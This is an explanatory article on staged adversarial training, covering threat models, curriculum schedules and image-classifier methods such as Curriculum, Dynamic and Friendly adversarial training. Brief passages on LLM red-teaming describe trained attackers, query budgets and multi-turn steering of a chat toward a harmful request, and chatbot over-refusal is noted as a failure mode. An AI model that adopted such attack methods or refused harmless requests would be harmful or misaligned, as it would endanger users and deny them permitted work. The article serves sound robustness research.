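# Staged adversarial training: raising attacker difficulty while training AI systems

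## What adversarial training is, and what it means to schedule the attacker

Adversarial training is a way of making a machine-learning system more reliable by training it on inputs or opponents chosen to make it fail. The system being trained is called the defender. The attacker searches for the defender's failures, and may be an algorithm, another trained model or a group of people. In staged adversarial training, the attacker grows stronger as training goes on. The schedule is the rule that sets which attacks the defender faces and when they get harder.

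In spam filtering, the filter is the defender, and the attacker is the spammer, who rewords his advertisement until it reaches the inbox. Instead of waiting for real spammers, a company can hire a red team, a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission. Suppose the red team finds that misspelling the product's name gets the message through. Engineers add the misspelled messages to the training data and retrain the filter, and the red team then attacks the new version. The company can schedule the attacker by hiring amateurs for the early rounds and professionals for the later ones.

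Claims about robustness mean little until someone states what the attacker may do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines a threat model as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The spammer wants his message delivered, can send test messages to his own account, and can change any word as long as the advertisement still sells something. He cannot break into the mail server and edit the filter. Without such limits, a claim that a system is robust is either untestable or trivially false, because the attacker could rewrite the network's weights.

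### The objective

The standard formula comes from work on image classifiers, where the attacker makes small changes to a picture so that the network mislabels it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\,\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

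Here x is an ordinary input, such as a photograph, and y is its correct label. D is the distribution of these pairs, and E, in front of the bracket, is the average over D. δ is the attacker's change to the input, and S is the set of changes that the threat model permits. L is the loss, a number that is large when the defender's answer is badly wrong, and θ is the defender's adjustable parameters. In the inner part of the formula, the attacker picks the permitted change that raises the loss most on each input. In the outer part, training adjusts the defender to make its average loss on those worst cases as small as possible. For a game-playing program or a chatbot, δ is loosely the opponent's play or the attacker's message.

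If the inner maximum were known exactly, a small enough loss would amount to a guarantee, because no permitted change could produce a higher one. But it is almost never known exactly. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes the inner problem as NP-hard, meaning that no efficient exact method is known, so every practical attack is an approximation. Attack strength is how close the approximation comes to the true maximum. If an email has three permitted rewordings, with losses of 0.2, 0.9 and 1.6, an attacker that tries all three returns 1.6. One that stops after the first two returns 0.9, and the defender then trains on an easier message than the threat model allows. In any training run, a falling loss can therefore mean that the defender has become strong or that the attacker is weak.

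That ambiguity shaped the history of the field. Early defenders trained models against an attack that took a single step in the direction of rising loss, but the models remained vulnerable to attacks that took several steps, according to *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (Bai, Luo and colleagues, 2021). Mądry and colleagues trained against projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps and pulls the image back inside S after each one.

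### What makes an attacker stronger

*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) divides attacker capability into knowledge, constraints and computational effort. In practice, a trainer can adjust more settings than these three. Some improve the attacker's search within fixed limits, and others change the limits.

The number of steps an attacker takes is part of the search, at least when the threat model doesn't limit computation. The attacker's skill and training are also part of the search. A professional finds weaknesses that an amateur misses under the same rules, and a language model trained to attack finds more than the same model that is only asked to attack.

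One limit on the attacker is how much it may change an input. In image work this is usually a number ε, and under the most common rule the attacker may not change any pixel by more than ε. Another limit is how much the attacker knows about the defender. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the best network of Mądry and colleagues kept a robust accuracy of 46% against attackers with full access to its internals and more than 64% against attackers without it. For language models, it also matters a good deal how many queries the attacker gets, meaning how often it may test an attempt on the defender before committing. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), an account of OpenAI's trained attacker, reports attack success rate as the share of test cases in which at least one attempt worked. This rate rose with the number of queries, and it reached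 higher values when the attacker could read each reply before writing the next attempt than when it made the same number of independent attempts. The number of conversation turns matters in a similar way, because an attacker with several turns can gradually steer a harmless exchange before making the harmful request.

Adding search steps brings the attacker closer to the worst case within the same limits, so early training prepares the defender for the same task it faces later. Widening the limits changes the task and can make it impossible. With a large enough ε, the attacker can turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, which leaves the defender no right answer to learn.

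### Why the order might matter

The min-max formula doesn't require a schedule. Taken literally, it means the defender faces the worst case from the first step. The argument for starting with weaker attacks comes from curriculum learning, which means training on easy examples first and harder ones later. *Curriculum Learning* (Bengio, Louradour and colleagues, 2009) gave the approach its name and traced the basic idea back at least to Jeffrey Elman's 1993 experiments on teaching a network a simple grammar.

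In one of their experiments, a network learned to distinguish rectangles, ellipses and triangles. It trained first on squares, circles and equilateral triangles, then switched to the general shapes at a preset point. The best results came from spending the first 128 passes through the data on the easy shapes, out of a maximum of 256. A network that saw both sets mixed from the start did significantly worse, so the extra examples alone do not explain the gain. They suggested that easy examples smooth the problem, so the learner settles into the right region of parameter space before it sees the harder examples.

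Bengio and colleagues also gave a formal definition of a curriculum. It requires that the weight on any given example never fall as the curriculum advances, so no example leaves the training set once it has entered. A schedule that replaces weak attacks with strong ones does not meet this condition.

A more specific argument applies when the defender learns only from reward. Suppose it gets 1 for withstanding an attack and 0 for failing, and withstands with probability p, so its average reward is p. A success is 1 − p above the average and a failure is p below it, so the variance is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p). This is 0 when p is 0 or 1, and peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5. Common training algorithms reinforce attempts that did better than average and discourage those that did worse. If the attacker is so strong that the defender always fails, or so weak that the defender always succeeds,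 every attempt gets the same reward and none does better or worse than average.

*LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) made this more precise for language models learning mathematics. Under some simplifying assumptions, the improvement from one training step has an upper bound proportional to p(1 − p) for algorithms that subtract the average reward. *No Regrets* (2024) interprets this product as the chance of improving multiplied by the room left for improvement.

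Many systems make a group of G attempts at each task and learn by comparing them. If all G attempts come out the same, the system learns nothing from them. *Goldilocks RL* (Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe, 2026) gives the chance of this as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. With the paper's group size of 16, it happens in about one in 33,000 groups at p = 0.5, in 19% of groups at p = 0.1, and in 85% at p = 0.01.

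Experiments on mathematics questions mostly agree with the argument. Foster and colleagues preferred questions with a high p(1 − p) and matched the best accuracy of ordinary training in 1.5 to 3.3 times fewer steps. In *Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning* (2025), a target success rate of one half worked best of those compared. But unlike a live attacker, a mathematics question does not get harder in response to the model's learning, so these results are better evidence for training at medium difficulty than for any method of getting that difficulty from a live attacker.

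The theory also has weaknesses. An upper bound on improvement doesn't guarantee any improvement, and Mahrooghi and colleagues call their own analysis a simplified intuition. If the algorithm also divides rewards by their standard deviation, Foster and colleagues find that the dependence on p(1 − p) drops out, while Mahrooghi and colleagues still derive a bound that shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1. In both analyses, the system learns nothing from a group in which every attempt scores the same. A middling success rate also doesn't show that improvement is possible. Someone guessing fair coin tosses is right half the time, which gives the maximum variance, but will never get better. *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (2021), on an agent playing Minecraft, addresses such false positives by measuring whether the success rate is rising.

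For security, the problem arises when p is close to 1. A defender that withstands 99 attacks in 100 has a reward variance of 0.0099, about 4% of the maximum, yet one failure in a hundred may still be far too many. Unless the attacker improves and brings p back down, learning more or less stops. An attacker that learns from the opposite reward succeeds with probability 1 − p, which gives the same variance, so it also more or less stops learning when it almost always fails.

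Little of this probably carries over to image classifiers. They learn from a graded loss and a correct label, so even a badly fooled network receives a signal about which way to move. In *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima*, Vastola, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed a small mathematical model in which an agent must learn to hit a target. When feedback was informative at any distance, training time grew only with the logarithm of the starting distance, and a curriculum helped only marginally. When the reward appeared only near the target, training time could grow exponentially, and without a curriculum the agent sometimes learned to make no effort. Their target stays still, unlike an attacker, but the contrast suggests that schedules should matter more for games and pass-or-fail language tasks than for labelled images. The usual argument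 for schedules in image work is different. Bai and colleagues report that very strong early attacks push examples well over the boundary between classes, and that gentler ones preserve accuracy on ordinary images.

### Three failures, and two kinds of test

The most common failure is overfitting to an attack, where the defender resists the attacks used in training but fails against others that the same threat model permits. The spam filter, for example, learns the red team's favourite misspellings and misses others. Wallace and colleagues give this as a reason to train an attacker, because collections of human and prompted attacks are limited in size and models quickly overfit to the patterns in them. Attacks outside the threat model, such as those with a larger ε, often succeed too, but they do not refute a claim of robustness within it.

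Forgetting means that a model loses resistance to earlier attacks as it trains on later ones. A spam filter retrained only on this year's spam may let last year's through, and a test that uses only the newest attacks will not reveal the loss.

The defender can also become less useful on ordinary inputs. A filter that blocks every message, for example, is perfectly robust but useless. Image classifiers can become less accurate on unaltered images, and chatbots can start refusing harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. Researchers disagree about whether some loss is unavoidable. Bai and colleagues cite work that demonstrates a trade-off in a simple classification task, and other work that found the classes in common image datasets are far enough apart that an accurate and robust classifier should exist.

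To detect overfitting, one can keep some attacks out of training and use them only for testing. These held-out attacks are easy to run and repeat, and they are a minimum standard. The evaluation checklist in *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) includes a rule against testing only with the attacks used in training. But held-out attacks are made before the defender is finished, and they cannot adapt to it as a fresh attacker trained or recruited against it can. Carlini and colleagues consider tests without adaptation to be "of very limited utility", and give the example of gradient masking, in which some defences scramble the gradients that an attack follows, so the attack fails even though the harmful inputs still exist. An attacker who knows about the masking can find those inputs by querying the network or switching to another loss function.

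Even a fresh attacker can prove that a system has a hole but not that it has none, because a different attacker or a larger budget might find one it missed. Using an attacker is still far better than random testing. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails once in a billion trials.

### Deciding when difficulty rises

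Trainers have used several rules, which differ mainly in how much they depend on the defender's progress.

- By the clock. The trainer fixes the changes in advance, as Bengio and colleagues did with their switch from easy shapes to general ones. This is simple to run and takes no account of whether the defender is ready.
- By a plateau in validation results. The attack stays the same until the defender stops improving against it on data set aside for checking, and then it gets harder.
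- By the defender's current errors. The trainer estimates what the defender gets right only some of the time and trains on that. Foster and colleagues do it by making eight attempts at each candidate question, Mahrooghi and colleagues by training a small second model to predict the spread of rewards before any attempt. For images, the attack can stop searching soon after it first fools the network.
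- By win rate. In a game the trainer keeps a pool of opponents and picks more often those that still beat the defender.
- By human rounds. People attack, engineers retrain, and people attack the new version. Difficulty rises if the recruits get better or if the easy holes have gone, and each round costs wages and weeks.
- By letting the attacker learn. Attacker and defender train at the same time, and nobody writes the timetable. Difficulty then depends on the attacker continuing to find new things, which it may not do: in preliminary runs with a single defender, Wallace and colleagues often saw their attacker collapse onto a narrow class of strategies.

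## Image classifiers: raising the number of attack steps

Between 2018 and 2020, three research groups tried to improve adversarial training for image classifiers by starting with a weak attacker and strengthening it as training went on. Later work has surpassed the robust accuracies they reported, and their methods are now mostly of historical interest. They are still worth studying in detail because a trainer working with images can control attack strength almost directly, by changing the number of search steps from one to ten, for example, while holding everything else fixed and measuring the effect. All three groups kept to the min-max idea of training on the attacker's worst permitted changes, or something close to it, and built their attackers from the same algorithm.

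### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, looks for the worst permitted change by walking uphill on the loss. At each step the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows for every pixel whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss. The attacker then moves every pixel by the same small amount α in the harmful direction. If a pixel has now strayed more than ε from its original value, the attacker pulls it back to the limit:

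$$x^{k} = \Pi\left(x^{k-1} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{k-1}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here x^k is the picture after k attack steps, the sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, and Π pulls the picture back within the limit ε. On CIFAR-10 the usual limit is ε = 8/255, or 8 of the 255 brightness steps between black and white.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the one-step version, with α equal to ε. It would find the exact worst case if the loss were linear in the pixels, because the slope would then be the same everywhere within the limit. In a real network the loss curves, so a step based only on the starting slope can miss the worst case. An attacker with more steps can recompute the slope and change direction, but each step requires another forward and backward pass through the network.

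### Curriculum Adversarial Training

*Curriculum Adversarial Training* (Cai, Du and colleagues, 2018) adjusts the attack's difficulty through the number of steps. Its attacker, PGD(k), starts at the original picture and takes k steps of size ε/k, so k steps in one direction bring a pixel exactly to the limit, ε. PGD(1) is FGSM, and PGD(0) leaves the picture unchanged.

Cai and colleagues were trying to fix a problem they saw in plain adversarial training, which uses the full-strength attacker from the first epoch (one pass through the training data). On CIFAR-10, the plainly trained network's robust accuracy peaked at about 45% on test pictures and then fell, while it kept rising on training pictures. Rice, Wong and Kolter studied this decline in 2020, and it became known as robust overfitting. The defender fits the attacked training pictures ever more closely, and what it learns stops applying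 to new ones. The usual precaution is to keep the version of the network that did best during training rather than the last one, as Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021) do in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*. Cai and colleagues blamed the attacker's early strength, so they used a schedule that raised it during training.

The schedule divides training into lessons. In lesson 0 the defender trains on ordinary pictures, in lesson 1 on pictures attacked by PGD(1), and so on up to a preset maximum (7 on CIFAR-10). After each epoch of lesson l, the trainer measures the share of validation pictures that the defender classifies correctly under every attack from PGD(0) to PGD(l). When that share has not risen for ten epochs, the trainer restores the best weights and starts the next lesson.

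With this schedule alone, the defender lost its robustness to earlier attacks. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, a network's robust accuracy against the six-step and seven-step attacks was almost 100% after lesson 7, but its accuracy against the six-step attack dropped below 10% during lesson 9. This is strange if extra steps only make the same attack stronger, because a defender that withstands nine steps should then withstand six. One possible explanation is that PGD(k) always starts from the same point and takes steps of ε/k, so each value of k produces changes from its own small set of sizes, and the defender may have learned to handle little besides those sizes.

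Cai and colleagues mixed the weaker attacks back in to stop the forgetting. In lesson 7, for example, each training batch held equal parts of PGD(0) through PGD(7). Before passing a picture to the network, they also rounded every pixel to 4 bits, which leaves 16 brightness levels instead of 256.

Their main score, empirical worst-case accuracy, was the share of test pictures that the defender still classifies correctly under every attack in a fixed set. The set contained PGD with 1 to 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps, an optimisation attack by Carlini and Wagner, and black-box attacks, which do not use the defender's internals. The table gives the results for DenseNet-161, the network that scored highest on CIFAR-10.

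| Training method | Up to 7 PGD steps, no rounding | All attacks, no rounding | All attacks, with rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 46.67% | 46.18% | 47.04% |
| Schedule | 63.85% | 41.40% | 61.25% |
| Mixing without a schedule | not given | 33.82% | 35.33% |
| Schedule and mixing | 73.05% | 1.20% | 69.27% |

Without rounding, the schedule made the defender better against attacks like those it had trained on but about five points worse against the full set. Mixing strengthened both effects. The defender withstood attacks of up to seven steps on 73% of pictures but withstood every attack in the full set on only 1%, which shows severe overfitting to the training attacks. The ten-epoch rule could not have detected this, because the validation score that controlled the schedule only included attacks no stronger than those in the current lesson.

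Plain training could fail in the same way. A plainly trained DenseNet-161 on SVHN scored 88% against the ten-step attack used in its training, 9% against 50 steps and 5% against 100. Testing only with the training attack would have missed that the network had almost no defence against longer attacks. Cai and colleagues therefore used an earlier version of the network, the one with the best worst-case accuracy on validation data. It scored 40.38%, which makes their baseline a fair one.

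The evidence for the order of attacks is in the last column of the table. With rounding in place, mixing scored 35.33% without the schedule and 69.27% with it, so the gain did not come only from training on attacks of many strengths. On SVHN, the same comparison gave a large gain for DenseNet-161 (41.88% to 74.58%) and a small one for ResNet-50 (72.67% to 75.66%). Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures fell about five points, from 95.70% to 90.36%. But every result in which the schedule beats plain training on the full set of attacks depends on the rounding.

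### Real robustness or hidden gradients?

The argument for rounding is that it reduces the number of different pictures an attacker can choose from. An attacker that may change pixels by any real number up to ε has infinitely many choices, but rounding makes many of them identical. A strong attacker will then often end up with the same picture that a weak attacker found, which the defender has already trained on.

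At ε = 8/255, this is partly true. Each of the 16 coarse levels covers about 16 of the original ones, so after a change of up to 8, a pixel rounds either to its own level or to one neighbouring level. However, a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). With two options for most of them, the attacker can still choose from something near 2^3072 images, and no training run can cover more than a tiny fraction of them. Rounding also enlarges some changes, because a pixel that crosses a boundary moves by a whole coarse level, about twice the change the attacker was allowed.

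Gradient masking is a concern here, especially because of the rounding. The output of rounding is flat except where it jumps, so an attacker working through it has no slope to follow. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) lists non-differentiable operations as a known form of masking and notes that attackers who adapted to such defences got past them. Cai and colleagues knew that earlier work had broken rounding when it was the only defence. They included black-box attacks, which are a partial check, but describe no attack designed to get around their own rounding.

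The results are mixed on whether rounding made the networks more robust or simply blinded the attacker. Blinding the attacker should have helped every network, but on CIFAR-10 rounding added less than a percentage point to plain training and about one and a half points to mixing alone. However, it raised the combination of schedule and mixing from 1.20% to 69.27%, turning the most fragile network in the comparison into the best. It is hard to see why coarser pixels would give the most real robustness to the network that strong attacks defeated most easily.

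Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019) later re-tested the Curriculum method on a wide network in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*. They measured a robust accuracy of 46.06% against 20-step PGD and 42.28% against a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack. Their main text describes the method as PGD training with a gradually rising number of steps, configured as in the original paper, and does not mention rounding. The scores are close to the 41.40% that Cai and colleagues got from the schedule without rounding and far from the 69.27% they got with it, so the re-test most likely left the rounding out. If so, it is good evidence that the schedule alone does little, but it provides no evidence about the rounding.

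*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) describes a further test that is easy to run. It raises the attacker's limit until the attacker can turn any picture into uniform grey. Accuracy should then fall to zero unless the defence is hiding its gradients. The 69.27% figure should be treated as unconfirmed until the rounding passes a test like this or withstands an attack designed around it.

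### Dynamic Adversarial Training

Wang and colleagues also had an objection to the dial itself. The number of steps is a poor measure of attack strength, they argued, because more steps can overshoot, and the same number of steps can produce a strong attack on one picture and a weak one on another. They proposed to measure how nearly finished each attack is. Their measure is the first-order stationary condition, or FOSC:

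$$c(x^k) = \max_{x \in X} \langle x - x^k,\, \nabla f(x^k) \rangle = \epsilon \lVert \nabla f(x^k) \rVert_1 - \langle x^k - x^0,\, \nabla f(x^k) \rangle$$

Here x⁰ is the original picture, x^k is the attacked picture so far, and X is the set of pictures within ε of the original. f is the loss, and ∇f is its gradient with respect to the pixels. The angle brackets multiply two lists of numbers entry by entry and add up the results, and the double bars add up the absolute values of a list's entries. If the gradient at x^k were the same everywhere in X, the term with the double bars would be the most the attacker could raise the loss from the original picture. The term after the minus sign would be how much of that rise the attacker has already achieved, and FOSC would be the rise still available.

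Take a picture with two pixels, a limit of 0.1 and a gradient of (3, −1). The absolute values add up to 4, so the attacker could gain at most 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. If its change so far is (0.1, 0), it has gained 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, and FOSC is 0.1. The attacker has used up its allowance on one pixel and has not touched the other. Darkening the other pixel gives the change (0.1, −0.1), the gain becomes 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, and FOSC is 0. (The example keeps the gradient the same at both points, which a real network would not.)

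When Wang and colleagues sorted attacked CIFAR-10 images by FOSC, accuracy fell and loss rose almost linearly as FOSC approached zero. A FOSC of zero only means that the attack can find no small change that would raise the loss further, so it may have reached a local maximum and missed a higher one. FOSC is also zero wherever the gradient vanishes, so a weak attack on a model that hides its gradients would appear to have converged.

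Wang and colleagues developed the schedule after observing that, in runs of 120 epochs, FOSC was much lower at epoch 10 than at epochs 60 and 100. This meant that the attacker easily found well-finished attacks against a defender that had hardly learned anything. To test their suspicion that training on these attacks did harm, they replaced ten-step PGD with FGSM for the first 20 epochs and changed nothing else. The final robust accuracy improved, and late in training over 35% of attacked pictures had a FOSC below 0.1, compared with under 30% without the change. At least in this setup, the strong early attacks were unnecessary and may have been harmful.

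Dynamic Adversarial Training replaces the sudden switch with a threshold that falls in a straight line:

$$c_t = \max\left(c_{\max} - \frac{t \cdot c_{\max}}{T'},\, 0\right)$$

At epoch t, PGD perturbs each picture until its FOSC is at most c_t or it has taken ten steps. (The inequality in the printed pseudocode appears to be reversed, since it contradicts both the text and the comment beside it.) On CIFAR-10, the threshold started at c_max = 0.5 and reached zero at T′ = 100, leaving 20 epochs at full strength. At epoch 50 the threshold is 0.25, and the attacker in the two-pixel example could stop at (0.1, 0). At epoch 90 it is 0.05, and the attacker would have to continue to (0.1, −0.1). The threshold follows a fixed schedule, although the number of steps varies by picture.

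Wang and colleagues also proved a convergence result that helps explain why the threshold should end at zero. If every attack stops with a FOSC of at most δ, the bound on the average squared gradient of the training objective has one part that shrinks as training gets longer and another that is proportional to δ and does not shrink. They assume that the loss has a single well-behaved peak within each picture's limit, which is a strong assumption for a neural network.

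On a small eight-layer network, robust accuracy against 20-step PGD was 40.02% for plain training, 40.12% for Curriculum and 42.40% for Dynamic. Accuracy against black-box attacks rose from 65.60% for plain training to 72.02% for Dynamic, mostly because accuracy on unaltered pictures rose from 66.31% to 72.17%. The black-box attacks did almost no damage to either network. The benefit also tended to shrink at small limits on pixel changes, such as 2/255, where the attacker's problem is easier and starting with weaker attacks helps less.

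### Friendly Adversarial Training

Both earlier schedules need someone to choose when the attacks get harder, or by how much. In *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) instead set the number of attack steps according to when the defender makes a mistake. The attacker runs PGD as usual but checks the defender's answer at every step. Once the defender is wrong, the attacker takes τ more steps, where τ is from 0 to 3, and stops. If the defender is never wrong, the attacker uses all its steps.

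This changes the attacker's objective from finding the permitted change with the highest loss to finding the one with the lowest loss among those that fool the defender by some margin. Zhang and colleagues' reason is that full-strength PGD pushes pictures far past the boundary between classes, into the region where the network places ordinary pictures of the wrong class. The defender then has to give nearly indistinguishable internal patterns different labels, such as cat and dog. Stopping early leaves the attacked picture close to the boundary, where training on it can correct the boundary's position without creating this conflict.

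The difficulty rises as the defender improves, with no preset schedule. Early in training, a step or two is enough to fool the defender, so the attacks are short. Later the attacker needs more steps. Zhang and colleagues saw the average number climb through training, with a small jump each time they cut the learning rate. They found that raising τ beyond about 2 no longer improved robust accuracy and kept lowering accuracy on unaltered pictures. The shorter attacks also save computation.

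Their first table compares the methods on a wide network, WRN-32-10, with every attacker limited to 8/255 at test time:

| Training method | Unaltered pictures | 20-step PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 87.30% | 45.80% | 46.80% |
| Curriculum | 77.43% | 46.06% | 42.28% |
| Dynamic | 85.03% | 48.70% | 47.27% |
| Friendly, trained at 8/255 | 89.34% | 46.13% | 46.82% |
| Friendly, trained at 16/255 | 87.00% | 49.86% | 48.65% |

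The headline figure of 49.86% comes from a network trained on changes twice as large as those used in testing. When trained at the same limit as the others, the Friendly method scored 46.13%, which made it about as robust as plain training and two points more accurate on unaltered pictures. Early stopping therefore seems to preserve ordinary accuracy and make a larger training limit usable. Plain training could not have used the larger limit, at least on the smaller ResNet-18, where its robust accuracy fell sharply once the training limit passed 0.06 (about 15/255). Zhang and colleagues copied the first three rows from Wang and colleagues instead of rerunning those methods, so differences of about a point are weak evidence.

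Dynamic was the only one of the three schedules to beat plain training by more than a point against PGD with the training limit held fixed. Its lead was 2.9 points against PGD but half a point against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which works on the margin between the right class and the highest-scoring wrong class. Curriculum lost 4.5 points against Carlini–Wagner and about ten on unaltered pictures.

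### Catastrophic overfitting

Using weak attacks throughout training, not just in the early epochs, would save computation. *Multi-stage Optimization based Adversarial Training* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2021) counts K + 1 backward passes per batch for training on a K-step attack, so FGSM needs 2 and ten-step PGD needs 11. In 2020 Wong and colleagues reported that FGSM training could rival PGD training if the attacker began from a random point within the limit. They also described a failure they called catastrophic overfitting, in which robust accuracy against multi-step attacks suddenly drops to almost zero partway through training and rarely recovers. This differs from robust overfitting, which is a slow decline on new pictures, because the defender has overfitted to the attack and the collapse appears on both training and test pictures.

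In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) recorded catastrophic overfitting on CIFAR-10. Accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. When Pan repeated the training and saved the network every 25 batches, the steepest part of the fall took only 75 batches. Meanwhile, accuracy on unaltered pictures rose and the network still resisted FGSM, so the training loss gave no sign of the problem. One FGSM-trained network in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) classified 84.89% of unaltered pictures correctly but 0.00% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

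To detect the collapse, the trainer has to regularly test the defender against a stronger attack than the one used in training. A slightly stronger attack may not be enough. In Pan's run, robust accuracy against a three-step attack climbed to 86% after ten-step PGD had already broken the network. Pan also found that before the collapse, the direction of the training attack drifted away from that of PGD, with their cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) falling from 0.79 to 0.32. The drift took 200 to 300 batches, which is too brief a warning for checks made once an epoch.

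Researchers agree on what the collapse looks like but not on why it happens. FGSM relies on the loss being roughly linear within the limit, and after the collapse the loss is strongly curved. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli examined the boundaries between classes and found that a new one had appeared along the direction of the FGSM change. A small change in that direction fooled the network, but the full-sized change, the only one FGSM tries, went past the misclassified region to a point the network classified correctly. This explains why the training attack stops working, but not why the loss becomes so curved.

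Later experiments contradicted several early explanations of the collapse. Wong and colleagues thought it happened because FGSM's changes were too uniform, with every pixel moving by the full ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) forced PGD to make the same kind of changes and saw no collapse. They suggested instead that random starting points help by making the average change smaller, but de Jorge and colleagues (2022) prevented the collapse with larger changes.

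Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) caused the collapse on purpose in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*. They added a faint pattern to each CIFAR-10 picture, a different one for each class, so that a network could tell the class from the pattern alone. They then trained with FGSM at limits of 4/255 and 6/255, where the original pictures cause no collapse. When the pattern was much weaker than the attacker's limit, the network's robustness stayed about the same. When it was much stronger, the network could rely on it safely because the attacker could not erase it. Training collapsed only when the two were about equal. Before the collapse the network used both the pattern and the picture, and afterwards it used only the pattern. They concluded that the collapse is a shortcut in which the network defeats FGSM by making the loss more curved,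 and can then return to easy features that a real attacker could exploit.

Pan explains the collapse in terms of the network's weights. Pan kept a running average of the weights, and this average stayed robust throughout the collapse. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by no more than 7.5% but removed 69–77% of the robustness. Since the loss is nearly flat along that path, nothing in training pulls the weights back. This partly fits the shortcut explanation, because it explains why the network stays collapsed. But Pan describes the weights as wandering off a plateau, while Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues say the network gains something by moving. Both accounts report a rise in accuracy on unaltered pictures, which seems to favour the view that the network gains something.

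The remedies mostly change the attack. Random starting points help up to a limit of about 8/255, and Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli extended this to 11/255 by not pulling the changed picture back within ε of the original. Andriushchenko and Flammarion added a penalty that keeps the loss close to linear, but it requires substantially more computation. At larger limits, the methods that use little computation still fall behind. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports AutoAttack results at four limits on CIFAR-100, a dataset with a hundred classes. At the smallest limit, a one-step method called N-FGSM nearly matched ten-step PGD training (22.68% against 23.78%). At the largest, N-FGSM fell to 0.00%, while PGD training kept 4.13%.

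Other remedies change the attack during training. Li and colleagues (2020) trained with one-step attacks, switched to PGD when they detected a collapse, and switched back once the defender had recovered. Wang, Song and colleagues found that even two-step PGD avoided the collapse on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They therefore rotated through ordinary pictures, one-step attacks and multi-step attacks, changing every epoch. In one variant, they raised the number of steps in the third stage from 1 to 2 to 3 during training. Averaged over the run, this takes the same amount of compute as FGSM alone, because the epochs on ordinary pictures require little compute.

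Two steps were enough there, which makes the SVHN network of Cai and colleagues look even more peculiar. It scored 88% against ten attack steps but 5% against a hundred. The attacker it trained against took ten steps, but from a fixed starting point and with a larger limit of 12/255. The scores resemble those seen in catastrophic overfitting, which suggests that a defender's protection depends on more than the number of steps. Starting with FGSM, as Wang, Ma and colleagues did in their 20-epoch test, is also risky. Their defender did not collapse, but a different network did at around epoch 13 in the FGSM run that Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli plot.

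Pan keeps the attack at one step. Whenever accuracy against ten-step PGD on validation images drops too far below its best value, the trainer replaces the current weights with their running average. This prevented collapse in all CIFAR-10 runs that used it, while half of the runs without it collapsed. The method does not work on plain FGSM training, where the running average eventually drifts too, so Pan combines it with penalties that keep the network's outputs on attacked and unaltered images close together.

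### CIFAR-10 in 2025 and 2026

Small networks have stayed near 50%. Pan's guarded method reached 50.45% under AutoAttack with a ResNet-18, which Pan believes is the best result for one-step training. *Robust Alignment* (2026) lists 50.09% and 49.40% for two established methods on a similar network. The progress is greater than it looks, because the earlier tables used 20-step PGD, a weaker test than AutoAttack. For example, one network in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* scored 51.31% against 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack.

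Large networks have reached much higher robust accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed 98 CIFAR-10 models published between 2018 and 2024 and listed on RobustBench, a public ranking based on AutoAttack. Their average robust accuracy at 8/255 was 53.44%. The best model reached 75.28%, with 93.6% on unaltered pictures. The best undefended classifier gets 99.5% of unaltered pictures right, so robustness still lowers ordinary accuracy by about six points. The 69.27% from 2018 is well above the later average, but it was measured on a milder set of attacks.

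AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024), simple randomised ensembles of networks built to mask their gradients came close to the best AutoAttack scores, but had almost no accuracy against an attacker who knew how they worked. The leading model on the ranking uses *MeanSparse* (2024), a technique that filters a network's internal signals after adversarial training. When its developers tested a ResNet-18 with an attack adapted to the filter, robust accuracy was 51.56% without the filter and 53.56% or 55.26% with it, depending on the filter's strength. This supports a real gain of a few percentage points, though the developers ran the test themselves and used a small network.

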